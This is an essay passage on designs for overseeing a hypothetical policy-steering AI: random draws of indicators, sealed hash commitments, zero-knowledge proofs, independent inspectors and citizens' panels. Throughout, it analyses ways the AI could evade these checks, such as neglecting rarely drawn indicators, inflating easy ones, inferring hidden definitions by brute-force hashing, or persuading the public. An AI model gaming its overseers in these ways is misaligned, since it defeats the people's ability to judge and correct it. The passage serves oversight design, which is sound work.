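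The draw is a much weaker deterrent to an AI that neglects one carefully chosen indicator. If that indicator has a 20% chance of being drawn, the penalty would have to be more than five times what the AI gains by neglecting it. The board could reduce this risk by always counting the most important indicators, such as those on catastrophic risk, and drawing only from the rest.

Even when a neglected indicator is drawn, the auditors may not notice the neglect. If they noticed it only half the time, the 69% would fall to about 42%. This is a reason to draw few indicators and examine them well, since a board that measured 8 instead of 40 could spend five times as much on each.

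The public has to trust whoever conducts the draw. Kroll and colleagues (2017) warn in *Accountable Algorithms* that randomness can hide favouritism, because any possible result looks legitimate. Someone could rerun a computerised draw in private until it gave the result they wanted. If the board wanted to protect the AI and could secretly draw ten times, it would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one set of 8 indicators that missed all five neglected ones.

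Physical draws can go wrong too. Dice may be weighted, and statisticians found that the 1969 US draft lottery was biased by month of birth. Kroll and colleagues suggest combining random numbers from several parties who distrust one another, using a procedure that makes the result unpredictable as long as at least one of the numbers is random. The government, the opposition and a citizens' group could each supply a number.

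A random draw discourages neglect, but it does little against gaming. If the AI can easily inflate an indicator, such as a count of repeal clauses, it will look good whenever the board draws that one. The draw also doesn't help with anything the pool omits. If none of the 40 indicators concerns minority languages, the board will miss the AI's neglect of them even if it counts all 40. Because the list is published, citizens can at least see the gap and complain.

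### Seal the text now and publish it later

Some indicators would be easy to fake if the AI saw them beforehand, but safer to reveal once it had acted. A board could handle these with a sealed commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. A simple version works like this:

1. The board writes its indicators, weights and pass marks in a file.
2. It adds a long random number.
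3. It puts the file and the number through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to find another text that gives the same one.
4. It publishes the string, for example in a newspaper, so that everyone knows when it made the commitment.
5. After the verdict, it publishes the file and the random number. Anyone can repeat the procedure and check that the string matches.

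The random number stops the AI from finding the text by testing guesses. Suppose the file contained only the pass mark for reversibility, a whole percentage from 0 to 100. Without the random number, the AI could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. If the board added a 256-bit random number, the AI would have to try about 10^77 numbers for each possible pass mark.

Sealing stops the board from choosing its standards after seeing the results. But the standards could be biased from the start, and the public would not find out until the board opened the file.

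A dishonest board might also seal a strict file and a lenient one, and later open whichever it preferred, so the law would have to allow only one commitment for each verdict. Kroll and colleagues note that an organisation could refuse to open its commitment, or destroy the information needed to open it. Everyone would then know that it had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. They suggest that an oversight body might assume the worst about the missing file, as courts sometimes do when someone destroys evidence. The board could avoid much of this problem by leaving a copy of the file and the random number with a court on the day it sealed them.

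A more advanced tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a fact about a secret without revealing the secret. Two millionaires could use one to find out which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. Kroll and colleagues describe how an organisation could seal its decision rule, its data and its decision separately, then prove that applying the rule to the data gives that decision. It could also prove that the rule has certain properties; the board, for example, might prove that its formula never uses the governing party's poll ratings.

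*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies the idea to governments that give access to encrypted data under rules that may be secret. The proposed system would keep both the official records and the rules hidden, but the public could still verify that the records complied with the rules, and nobody could backdate a record.

Requiring officials to prove that they followed a secret rule would catch those who broke it, but citizens still could not judge the rule itself. The proofs also need a rule that a computer can apply, so a board that reached its verdict by discussion could not use them to show that it had judged well. The proofs would not show that the data were true either, so if the AI had drafted misleading files, the board could produce a valid proof of a mistaken verdict.

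The delay can keep people from catching a mistake in time. Suppose that in March the AI recommends the treaty with the five-year exit window. The country ratifies it in June, and the board opens its file the following January. A lawyer then notices that the board's definition wrongly counts the treaty as reversible, but she is seven months too late to stop the ratification.

Each opening also uses up some of the board's indicators. If there are four good ways to measure reversibility and the board reveals one a year, the AI will know all of them after four years. The board could slow this down by sealing each indicator separately and opening only 8 each year, drawn at random. A list of 40 would then last five years if the board never reused an indicator. Sealing the criteria themselves would achieve little, because the board can't replace them once they are known.

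### Let inspectors see everything

Independent inspectors could read the hidden text while there was still time to object. The board would give them all 40 indicators, the data and its calculations. The inspectors would repeat some of the measurements and publish an opinion on whether the verdict was sound.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar system for the companies that develop the most capable AI. They argue that outsiders cannot judge how far to trust these companies from published information alone, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors would see private material, such as the inner workings of models, training records and notes of meetings, and publish conclusions that others could rely on. The proposal does not cover government boards, but inspectors could examine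 the board in much the same way, and the board could use such auditors to examine the AI's developer.

Under the proposal, auditors would test models in a secure environment that stopped the auditors from leaking the company's secrets. The environment would also stop the company from watching the tests and preparing its models for them. Companies would promise not to view, keep or train on the test material without the auditors' consent. Auditors could plant distinctive data in the tests to help show later whether a model had been trained on them.

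Brundage and colleagues also mention dividing an audit so that different people see different parts. This would matter for the board because every extra reader could leak the indicators. Suppose 30 inspectors and officials know the indicators, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in any year. The chance of at least one leak is 26% in the first year and 78% over five years. If each person saw only 10 of the 40 indicators, a single leak would do less damage, but nobody could judge the whole list.

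The value of an audit depends on how much the auditors check for themselves. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors work for a few weeks and accept most of what the company tells them. At the next, they spend months and rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. At the highest, they could detect deliberate deception by a well-resourced company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the top two levels were not yet feasible.

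Inspectors who only read the board's description of its methods would be near the bottom of this scale. They would learn much more by rechecking a sample of past decisions themselves.

Brundage and colleagues recognise that Goodhart's law applies to audits too. Fixed standards also age quickly, because AI can change within months while standards often take years to update. They propose keeping the general goals of an audit stable and letting auditors change their methods. Auditors would choose their own metrics instead of accepting the company's, but would record their questions and criteria for success before they saw the results. If the board's inspectors sealed such a record, they could commit to their questions and criteria in advance without revealing them to the AI.

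The company's directors, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public could get a summary, which the auditor would confirm was fair. The public would then have to trust the auditors instead of the board, and the auditors might have interests of their own. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have no financial stake in the companies they audit and to receive pay that does not depend on what they find. They also propose an independent body to audit the auditors. This would make collusion harder, but the public would still have to rely on auditors whose evidence it could not see.

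The inspectors' own use of AI could be another weakness. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The inspectors could not safely use the steering AI or a closely related model for this, because it would be reading the criteria the board uses to judge it.

A legislative committee could have the same access. Its members would have a better claim than technical experts to decide how much stability to give up for reversibility, and voters could remove them. But members of the governing party might not object if a board favoured their party, and few legislators could check a statistical model. A committee that included the opposition and employed its own inspectors would probably work better than legislators or technical experts alone.

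### Let a citizens' panel judge afterwards

All four arrangements so far depend on a complete list of indicators, which the AI can study if the board publishes it or somebody leaks it. The board could avoid this risk by not writing a list. Each year, after the AI had finished its work, officials would choose 100 citizens at random and show them the most important decisions it had influenced. The panel would hear witnesses who disagreed, then decide whether the AI's influence had been good and whether to narrow its role. They could also consider harms that nobody had thought to measure, such as the decline of a minority language.

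The AI could still try to predict what such a panel would approve. It might learn to recommend policies that were easy to defend in a week of hearings, or spend the year persuading the public that its advice was good. Choosing the members afterwards would stop it from targeting them individually, but not from influencing everyone. If each panel published its reasons, the AI could gradually piece together an approximate list of the criteria.

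Chance would also affect the verdict. Suppose 55% of the public would approve of the AI's influence after hearing the evidence. A random panel of 100 would still have a majority against it about 13% of the time. With 400 members, that figure would fall to about 2%.

Panel members might also confuse a bad decision with bad luck. If they knew a treaty had collapsed, they would find it hard to judge whether signing it had been sensible at the time. The organisers could hide the outcome from half the panel and see whether the two halves reached different verdicts.

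A more basic objection is that the AI would not have fair notice, meaning a chance to know the standard before being judged by it. Dan-Cohen observes that rules of conduct often guide people by indicating what courts will do. He thinks that in most cases the expectations this creates may be reason enough for courts to apply a matching rule. Whether anyone can be unfair to an AI is uncertain, but a minister who followed the AI's advice could reasonably feel wronged if a panel condemned the decision by a standard nobody had mentioned. Without notice, the AI would also have little guidance and might avoid good policies that a panel could dislike.

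The board could answer much of this objection by publishing its broad criteria and asking the panel only to apply them. The law does something similar when it requires drivers to take reasonable care without listing every careless act. The AI would then know what the panel was supposed to care about, though not exactly how the panel would judge a particular treaty. The panel could also be limited to changing the AI's future role, with no power to punish ministers for past decisions.

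### Which arrangements combine well?

Nobody has tried these arrangements on a steering AI, so the entries in this table, and the combinations that follow, are inferences.

| Arrangement | In the 40-indicator example | What it protects against best | Whom the public must trust | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria, hide measurements | The board says that reversibility matters but hides its five-year definition | Tricks that depend on the exact definition | The board, to measure what it says it measures | The AI works out the definition |
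| Random draw | The board publishes all 40 indicators and later draws 8 | Neglect of a large part of the list | Whoever conducts the draw and measures the 8 | The AI fakes the indicators, or the list omits something important |
| Sealed commitment | The board publishes a string in January and the text after the verdict | A board that changes its standards to suit the results | The board, to choose good standards in the first place | The harm happens before the board opens the text |
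| Inspectors | Inspectors see all 40 indicators, the data and the calculations | Mistakes and misconduct by the board | The inspectors | Someone leaks the list, or the inspectors protect the board |
| Citizens' panel | 100 citizens review the year's largest decisions | Harms that no indicator covers | The panel, and whoever selects its evidence | The AI persuades the public, or the panel judges by luck |

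Sealing and inspection work well together because inspectors could object to a bad definition while the text was still secret, and the seal would prevent them and the board from quietly rewriting it later. Sealing is also so easy that a board that hides a written measurement has little excuse for not sealing it.

The random draw and the citizens' panel also make up for each other's weaknesses, because the draw gives the AI a reason to attend to everything on the list and the panel can notice what the list leaves out. If a panel found that the AI's education policies had harmed a minority language, the board could add an indicator of that harm to the following year's list.

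A board could use all five by treating some indicators differently from others. It would publish its criteria and their relative importance. It might judge that 25 of its 40 indicators, such as a well-designed examination of officials, were hard to raise without doing something useful, and that the other 15, such as the survey of trust, were easy to fake. It would publish the 25 and seal each of the other 15 separately, and inspectors would see all of them. After the AI had finished its work for the year, a public draw would choose 5 published indicators and 3 sealed ones, and the board would open only those 3. The sealed indicators would last five years.

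Very large decisions would need a separate review, because a yearly verdict comes too late to prevent permanent harm. If the AI recommended a treaty the country could never leave, the inspectors and a citizens' panel should examine it before the government signed.
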